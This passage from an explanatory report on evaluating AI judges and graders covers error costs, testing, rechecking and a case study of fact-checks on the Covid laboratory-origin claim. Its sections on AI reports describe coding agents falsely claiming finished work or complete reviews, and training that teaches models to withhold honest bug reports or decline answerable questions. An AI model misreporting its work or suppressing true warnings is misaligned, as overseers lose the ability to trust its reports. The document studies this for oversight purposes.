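Real graders can be worse than this on hard questions. Gupta and Joshi cite one that rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter, although this was measured outside training. Early in one of Xu and colleagues' training runs, the rule-based grader found no correct answer to 50% of the questions, but only 35% actually had none. Neither study measured how much the mistakes on hard questions alone lowered the final score, so the claim that they lower it most rests on the arithmetic.

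### Pricing an AI's reports

An overseer, human or AI, often has to decide whether to believe an AI agent's report on its own work. The harm from wrongly believing or wrongly doubting a report depends on the kind of report.

| Report | True, but the overseer disbelieves it | False, but the overseer believes it |
|---|---|---|
| "The task is done" | Someone checks or repeats finished work | Unfinished work goes into use, and other agents build on it |
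| "The result is sound" | A good result goes unused or waits for another check | People rely on a bad result |
| "There is a danger" | Nobody deals with the danger | People stop work to look for a problem that doesn't exist |

Coding agents sometimes report that a task is done when it isn't. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports with records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In another case from the same collection of conversations, an agent combined two versions of a program, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the work to the wrong place. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users reported, misrepresented actions made up 10.3%. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting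 that it had updated them all.

When users challenged a claim and the agent admitted the problem, sorting it out took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded computer time. Suppose a check takes five minutes and always settles the matter. By the rule for withholding a verdict, the overseer should accept a report unchecked only if its probability of being true is at least 1 − U/E, where U is the time the check takes and E is the time lost by believing a false report. If E is 12.7 minutes, the cutoff is 61%, and the overseer can just accept the average report, since 63% of reports contained no false or unsupported claim. If E is an hour, the cutoff is 92%, and the overseer should check the average report.

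The higher figure is probably more realistic for important work, because the recorded time leaves out the user's own time and the mistakes nobody noticed. But some of the unfaithful claims were minor, such as a wrong count of files, and would not justify much checking.

Yang and colleagues also built an automatic checker, which caught 87% of the unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged about 2% of the faithful ones. Of the claims it flagged, 91% were unfaithful, which implies that about a fifth of all the claims were. If agents improved until only 2% of their claims were unfaithful, and the checker's error rates stayed the same, only about 44% of its flags would be correct.

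In one false debunking, the checker rejected an agent's report that an installation command had created a file, because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. But the file hadn't existed before, and the command normally creates it. An overseer that demands proof of every routine step will doubt many true reports.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) report a sound result in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They planted defects in collections of files, such as mathematical proofs or the code of a payments service, and asked 12 models to review them. In 68% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 53% of these incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed that the review was complete, and in another 28% it didn't mention the gap.

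Agents opened every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in another 409. Even if they had claimed a complete review in all 366, only 47% of such claims would have been true. The researchers designed the tasks to be demanding, so the share of true claims may be higher in everyday work.

Reviews that falsely claimed to have opened every file missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for reviews that did open every file. Suppose a program has a 20% chance of containing a serious defect, and a reviewer reports none. If the reviewer opened every file, the probability that the program is sound rises from 80% to about 93%. If the reviewer only claimed to have done so, it rises to about 87%. An overseer who thinks that releasing a defective program is ten times as bad as delaying a sound one should require a probability of 91% before release, so believing the false claim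 would lead them to release a program they should delay. The overseer can avoid this by checking the agent's log, which records the files it opened.

Suppose an agent warns that a program is deleting customers' backups. Pausing the program would waste two hours if the warning is false, while ignoring a true warning would mean losing 500 hours of work. The overseer should therefore pause the program if the probability that the warning is true exceeds 2/502, or about 0.4%. A warning that is probably false can meet this threshold, but it doesn't justify telling customers that their backups are gone. The threshold should rise if false warnings become so frequent that people start to ignore them.

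### Does disbelief teach silence?

An overseer that repeatedly disbelieves a system's true warnings may also teach it to hedge them or stop making them. This can happen only if the overseer's verdicts affect the system's training or memory, and only if some other report, such as "no problems found", is rewarded more.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested what happens when the other report earns more. They trained small models to say whether short programs were correct. "Correct" always earned a fixed payment, even when the program had a bug. "Buggy" earned a payment only if the model supplied an input that made the program fail. In the simplest version of their analysis, reporting a bug is the better choice when

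acceptance rate × payment for an accepted bug report > payment for "correct"

Before this training, a checker accepted 73.5% of one model's bug reports, so the reward for an accepted report had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for answering "correct" for reporting a bug to break even. Most runs well below this break-even point ended with the model failing to report most bugs, while no run above it did.

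The researchers also used logic puzzles with a similar choice. In some runs they rewarded the honest answer at random, regardless of the model's evidence. By the end of every such run below the break-even point, the model gave the honest answer in at most a fifth of the cases where it was needed. In one set of puzzles, a simple classifier could still read the truth from the model's internal activity, so the model had stopped reporting something it could still detect. When the reward depended on the evidence, some models just below the break-even point went back to giving the honest answer, because their evidence improved and the checker accepted more of it.

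I infer, without direct evidence, that the same applies to disbelief. If an overseer disbelieved a fifth of the valid bug reports, the acceptance rate would fall from 73.5% to 58.8%, and an accepted bug report would have to earn 1.70 times the reward for "correct" to break even. Raising the reward works only up to a point. At three times the break-even reward, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

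Hedging can arise in a similar way. In *Abstention as an Action*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models with a score that added a point for a right answer, subtracted points for a wrong one and gave nothing for declining. When answering every question lost points on average, training could push a model towards declining them all. Within ten training steps, models were declining questions they could still answer.

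False debunkings could create that condition. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and a model is right 80% of the time, so answering everything earns an average of 0.2 points per question. If the grader rejects a tenth of the correct answers, the average falls to −0.12. This calculation again extends the experiment, because Che and colleagues didn't study wrongful rejections. Their remedy was to make the model always answer and state its confidence, reward it for accuracy on both, and decide only afterwards which answers to withhold.

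*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) also found that telling models about a penalty hardly changes how often they decline to answer, so any such effect would probably have to come through training.

These experiments establish that training can suppress honest reports when another answer earns more reward. None of them tested whether a system stops giving well-supported warnings after an overseer repeatedly disbelieves them. It is also unknown whether real overseers disbelieve true reports often enough to suppress them. A disbelieved system might also change how it reports, as Qwen did when it switched to Chinese, and the change could be an improvement if the overseer responds to evidence.

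There is somewhat more evidence that a grader that accepts claims too easily teaches systems to exaggerate. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI blamed on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders may also mark down a report for admitting that the work is incomplete, but they didn't test this.

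Punishing every false claim isn't enough, because a system can avoid false claims by leaving things out. Yang and colleagues propose testing graders with three reports of the same work: one exaggerated, one accurate, and one that hedges too much. All three should get the same credit for the work, and the accurate one should get the highest score for honesty. If the overseer can't confirm a warning, a developer could record the verdict as "unconfirmed" and leave it out of the training rewards until somebody has investigated.

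## Testing the rule and correcting wrong verdicts

Before releasing an AI judge, a developer should test it on claims with known answers. After release, someone has to keep checking its verdicts and correcting the wrong ones, including some that were reasonable when the judge gave them.

### Choosing the claims

The test needs similar numbers of true and false claims, and each false claim should be matched with a true one that is on the same subject, from about the same date and equally surprising. If the set contains an invented report of a bridge collapse, it should also contain a report of a real one. Otherwise a judge could score well by doubting anything dramatic.

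Existing collections often have too few true claims, because fact-checkers mostly write about falsehoods. *CAAFC* (2026) presents a fact-checking system and tests it on recent claims, 182 false and eight true. The system called two of the eight true claims false, a false debunking rate of 25%. With so few true claims, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 65%.

Some of the true claims should be newer than the model's training data. Sun and colleagues collected such claims from Wikipedia's "Current events" page for 2024 and 2025, and kept only those that were new to every model they tested. A recent publication date doesn't guarantee that a claim is new. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) found that some newly published fact checks concern old events or policies, or combine several old facts, so a model can judge them from memory. The set also needs old but obscure truths, such as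 the founding date of a village school.

The answer key should have a third label for claims that the evidence doesn't settle. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, built a test from 1,913 claims that language models made when answering questions about misleading Japanese social media posts. Human checkers labeled 29% of the claims "not enough information", although they nearly always had relevant-looking pages to read. Only a quarter of the claims directly answered the question, and all six models tested judged these claims less accurately than the ones giving supporting details. An average over all the claims would hide this difference, so a developer should score the most important claims separately.

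### Scoring the verdicts

The developer should report how many true claims and how many false claims the judge affirmed, denied and left undecided. Suppose a judge affirms 250 of 500 true claims, denies 10 and answers "unsure" to 240. The developer could advertise a false debunking rate of 2%, but the rate is about 4% among the true claims the judge decided, and the judge left nearly half undecided. The developer should count crashes and timeouts separately, because a judge that fails to answer hasn't doubted the claim.

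The next step is to check calibration near each threshold, separately for each kind of claim. This takes a lot of claims, because if a perfectly calibrated judge rates 100 claims 80% likely to be true, anywhere from about 72 to 88 of them could turn out true by chance.

The last step is to calculate the total harm from the errors under every plausible assumption about how much worse one kind is than the other. A recent test of automatic graders shows that a catch rate can't replace this calculation.

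### Graders that reject everything

In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write verifiers, small programs that check whether a task has been done properly. A verifier should accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one. The researchers ran the verifiers on 4,993 solutions to 222 tasks, such as fixing a program or handling a bank customer's request.

All 19 models wrote verifiers that were better at rejecting invalid solutions (79% to 96% rejected, depending on the model) than at accepting valid ones (21% to 70% accepted). Many of the verifiers rejected every solution to their task. In detailed records for nine of the models, these verifiers produced between 87.9% and 96.0% of each model's false rejections. They also raised the model's average catch rate, because a verifier that rejects everything scores 100% on invalid solutions.

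In one task, an agent had to submit a credit card application for a customer. The agent's verifier had a list of permitted operations that left out a harmless lookup the task allowed, so it rejected all nine valid solutions.

The agents could test their verifiers before submitting them. Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty verifiers. For eight of these, the agent had tried only valid solutions that the faulty check happened to allow. For the other eight, the agent had never seen a valid solution pass. The researchers chose these cases to explain known failures, so the even split may not be typical.

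The developer of an AI judge should confirm that it affirms some true claims on every topic, then test it on true claims with unusual wording or sources. Error rates for each topic would show whether the judge denies every claim about, say, local crime.

The answer key needs testing too. Yin and colleagues discarded 45 of their original 267 tasks because the official graders were faulty. In 35 of those tasks, the grader counted skipped tests as passes.

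Finally, the developer should test the complete system that people will use. On a scale where 100 is perfect and always giving the same answer scores 0, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54 in the agent software that all the models shared and 66 in Anthropic's own software. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53 in the shared software and 26 in OpenAI's. Reasoning settings also differed between the programs, so the software may not explain the whole change.

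### When the better judge changes

In the shared software, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall score, 53.4 and 52.9. Kimi K3's verifiers accepted 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected 83.2% of invalid ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol's verifiers accepted 56.8% and rejected 96.0%. Given 500 valid and 500 invalid solutions, Kimi K3's verifiers would make 149 false debunkings and 84 false endorsements, and GPT-5.6 Sol's would make 216 false debunkings and 20 false endorsements. These figures count a missing decision as a mistake.

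The table gives the total penalty, counting each false debunking as 1. The last two columns are for programs that always give the same answer.

| Cost of a false endorsement | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Accept everything | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 170 | 221 | 125 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 191 | 226 | 250 | 500 |
| 1 | 233 | 236 | 500 | 500 |
| 4 | 485 | 296 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 20 | 1,829 | 616 | 10,000 | 500 |

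GPT-5.6 Sol makes 67 more false debunkings than Kimi K3 and 64 fewer false endorsements, so it is the better judge when a false endorsement is more than about 1.05 times as bad as a false debunking. If a false endorsement is more than about 14 times as bad, rejecting everything does less harm than using either model, and the developer should find a better judge or have people check what the model accepts.

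The base rate matters as much as how bad each error is. If 900 of the 1,000 solutions were valid, GPT-5.6 Sol would be better than Kimi K3 only if a false endorsement were more than 9.4 times as bad as a false rejection. A developer who considers it four times as bad should choose GPT-5.6 Sol when half the solutions are valid and Kimi K3 when 90% are.

If the developers agree only that a false endorsement is between two and ten times as bad, they should choose GPT-5.6 Sol for the even stream, because its weighted error is lower throughout that range. For judges that give probabilities, a common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome. Flores and colleagues explain that it averages the weighted error over every possible ratio, including unreasonable ones. Their software, briertools, limits the average to a range that the developer chooses.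 *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* reports that net benefit and a cost curve based on the Brier score rank the same model best at any single threshold, so the choice of method matters less there.

### Mistakes that nobody looks for

Once the judge is in use, there is no answer key to check its verdicts against. False debunkings are especially hard to notice because people who read that a claim is false usually drop the matter. A journalist who believes a tip is false won't make the phone call that would have confirmed it, and the lack of confirmation may then seem to support the verdict.

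Labels on social media can have this effect on a large scale. Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice president, reported that the company put warnings on about 40 million posts about Covid-19 in March 2020, based on around 4,000 articles by fact-checkers, an average of 10,000 posts per article (Rosen (2020), in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*). When people saw a warning, 95% of the time they didn't go on to view the post. Some of them would have skipped it anyway, but few could notice a mistaken warning.

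Someone should therefore recheck a random sample of the claims that the judge has denied. If a share e of its "false" verdicts are wrong, the chance of finding at least one mistake in n rechecks is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

| Share of "false" verdicts that are wrong | Rechecks needed for a 95% chance of finding a mistake |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

If the developer rechecks 59 verdicts and all of them are right, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. Estimating a rate of about 5% to within two percentage points either way takes about 460 rechecks. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim to have people verify claims from scratch. At that price, 59 rechecks would cost about $440 and 460 would cost about $3,450.

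These figures apply when 5% of the "false" verdicts are wrong, which is different from the judge denying 5% of true claims. Suppose a judge denies 5% of true claims and catches 90% of false ones. If 90% of the claims it receives are true, a third of its "false" verdicts are wrong, and eight rechecks are enough. If only 10% are true, about 0.6% of its "false" verdicts are wrong, and almost 500 rechecks are needed.

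The people doing the rechecks can miss mistakes too. If they recognise only 80% of them, detecting a 5% error rate takes 74 rechecks. Hiding the judge's verdict and mixing in some claims it affirmed helps keep them from guessing the answer. They should look for evidence the judge didn't have, and return to some claims months later, when more may be known. When they find a mistake, they should search for others like it, since one bad assumption can affect a whole topic.

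### Does it matter who makes the claim?

A judge may also doubt some people more than others. If it trusted an accountant more than a cook who made the same claim, it would risk the testimonial injustice described earlier. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, tested for this by attaching invented profiles of the people posting to claims that PolitiFact had already rated. They compared lower-status jobs, such as line cook, with higher-status ones, such as accountant.

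The researchers first looked at post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Of the recipes they could properly test, only the openly published Tülu 3 made models doubt people with lower-status jobs more, and the effect was less than one percentage point. Meta's post-training of the same raw model didn't have this effect. In OLMo-2 32B, a model trained with a version of the Tülu recipe, the job changed the verdict in only about 2% of matched pairs, and after training those changes favoured neither group.

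In October 2026, AlDahoul and Zaki tested seven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 800 claims. None doubted lower-status posters more, and Claude Haiku 4.5 doubted them slightly less. All seven reacted when a profile mentioned two earlier posts that fact-checkers had rated false, so the models weren't ignoring the profiles.

The researchers found a much larger problem when they removed the profiles. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 called 68% to 70% of true claims false. Both were answering from memory with reasoning switched off, so they might do better in ordinary use. But a developer who checked only for unequal treatment would have passed both models, even though they called most true claims false whoever made them.

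Anyone repeating this kind of test should also vary details that can't matter, such as a star sign, because otherwise a random shift could look like prejudice. In one model, training changed responses to a favourite-colour emoji about as much as responses to a job.

### The laboratory-origin claim

Rechecking sometimes shows that a verdict was too confident even though nobody knows whether the claim is true, as happened with the claim that the Covid-19 virus was made in a laboratory.

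In September 2020, a guest on Tucker Carlson's television programme called the Covid-19 virus "man-made". PolitiFact rated the claim "Pants on Fire", its harshest label, and stated that the virus's genetic structure ruled out manipulation (Funke, 2020, *Tucker Carlson guest airs debunked conspiracy theory*). On 8 February 2021, Facebook began to remove posts claiming that Covid-19 was "man-made or manufactured". According to Rosen, Facebook had consulted the World Health Organization (WHO) and other health bodies, and it warned that it might remove accounts that repeatedly shared such claims.

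Both decisions changed that May. On 17 May, PolitiFact removed its fact check from its database for a fuller review, because more experts now disputed that the virus could not have been manipulated. It kept the original text online below an editor's note that called the claim "unsupported by evidence and in dispute". On 26 May, Facebook stopped removing the claim, citing continuing investigations into the virus's origin.

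Neither decision was evidence that the claim was true. Calling a claim "unproven" only withholds a verdict. Suppose a judge calls a claim "false" when it is at most 10% likely to be true. If doubts about the evidence raise a claim's probability from 5% to 15%, the judge should change its answer from "false" to "unproven", but the claim is still 85% likely to be false.

PolitiFact itself didn't apply the distinction consistently. On the day it withdrew the first fact check, it added a note to an older one, *Health misinformation site promotes conspiracy about coronavirus* (2020), which covered a website's claim that scientists had engineered the virus. PolitiFact called that claim "unsubstantiated" in the note but kept the rating "False". The website had also claimed that every virology laboratory to analyse the virus knew it was engineered. PolitiFact had good grounds for calling the second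 claim false, and could have rated the two separately.

It also matters which laboratory claim a verdict covers. A natural virus could have escaped from a laboratory that was studying it, and even the original "Pants on Fire" article acknowledged that its evidence didn't rule this out. Facebook's ban named only the claim that the virus was man-made. A reader could easily mistake a verdict on one claim for a verdict on both.

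The evidence still favours an animal origin for COVID-19. WHO (2025) reports that its 27 expert advisers reached this conclusion after more than three years of work, but that China had not shared early genetic sequences or information about work at laboratories in Wuhan. An article on the University of Nebraska Medical Center's website adds that the group found no scientific evidence that the virus was deliberately manipulated and then escaped. In Nature's *COVID’s origins*, 23 of the advisers wrote that certainty was impossible without more data. Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026) reports that some US intelligence agencies lean towards an accidental leak, with low to moderate confidence, while virologists who study the question are much less divided.

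So nobody yet knows for certain whether PolitiFact's original verdict was a false debunking. Either way, PolitiFact was too confident, because it treated a disputed assertion as settled. A developer should count cases like this separately from proven mistakes. Otherwise every withdrawn "false" verdict would look like a denial of a true claim.

### Reopening, dating and retracting

Every verdict should state the date of its evidence. Niwa and colleagues found that 46% of the questions in their test had answers that could change, for example because a company or regulator might revise its policy. They therefore gave each claim a reference date. The claim that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money was false on 15 February 2026, but a new law could make it true.

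The judge should also record which evidence its verdict depends on, so that someone can reopen the case if that evidence changes. PolitiFact's verdict depended on experts who thought manipulation was impossible, so serious disagreement from other experts was a good reason to reopen it. A large number of complaints is a poor reason, because an organised group can send thousands. As with a medical test, new evidence matters only if it could move the claim's probability across a threshold.

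What to do next depends on what changed.

| What changed | What to do with a "false" verdict |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence shows that the claim was true | Change it to "true" and record a false debunking |
| The evidence against the claim turns out to be weak | Change it to "unproven" and record an overconfident verdict |
| The facts changed after the verdict | Keep the old verdict with its date and add a new one |
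| The judge assessed a different claim from the one people were making | Withdraw it and assess the right claim |

The old verdict should stay visible, with the date and reason for the change, as it did on PolitiFact's page. Deleting it would leave people who remember it unsure whether it still stands. If a platform removed posts because of the verdict, it should restore them where it can.

A correction has to reach the people who saw the mistake. If software copied one verdict to 10,000 posts, it should update all 10,000. In December 2020, Facebook was already notifying people after it removed Covid-19 misinformation they had interacted with. A platform could similarly tell people that it had wrongly labelled something they read.
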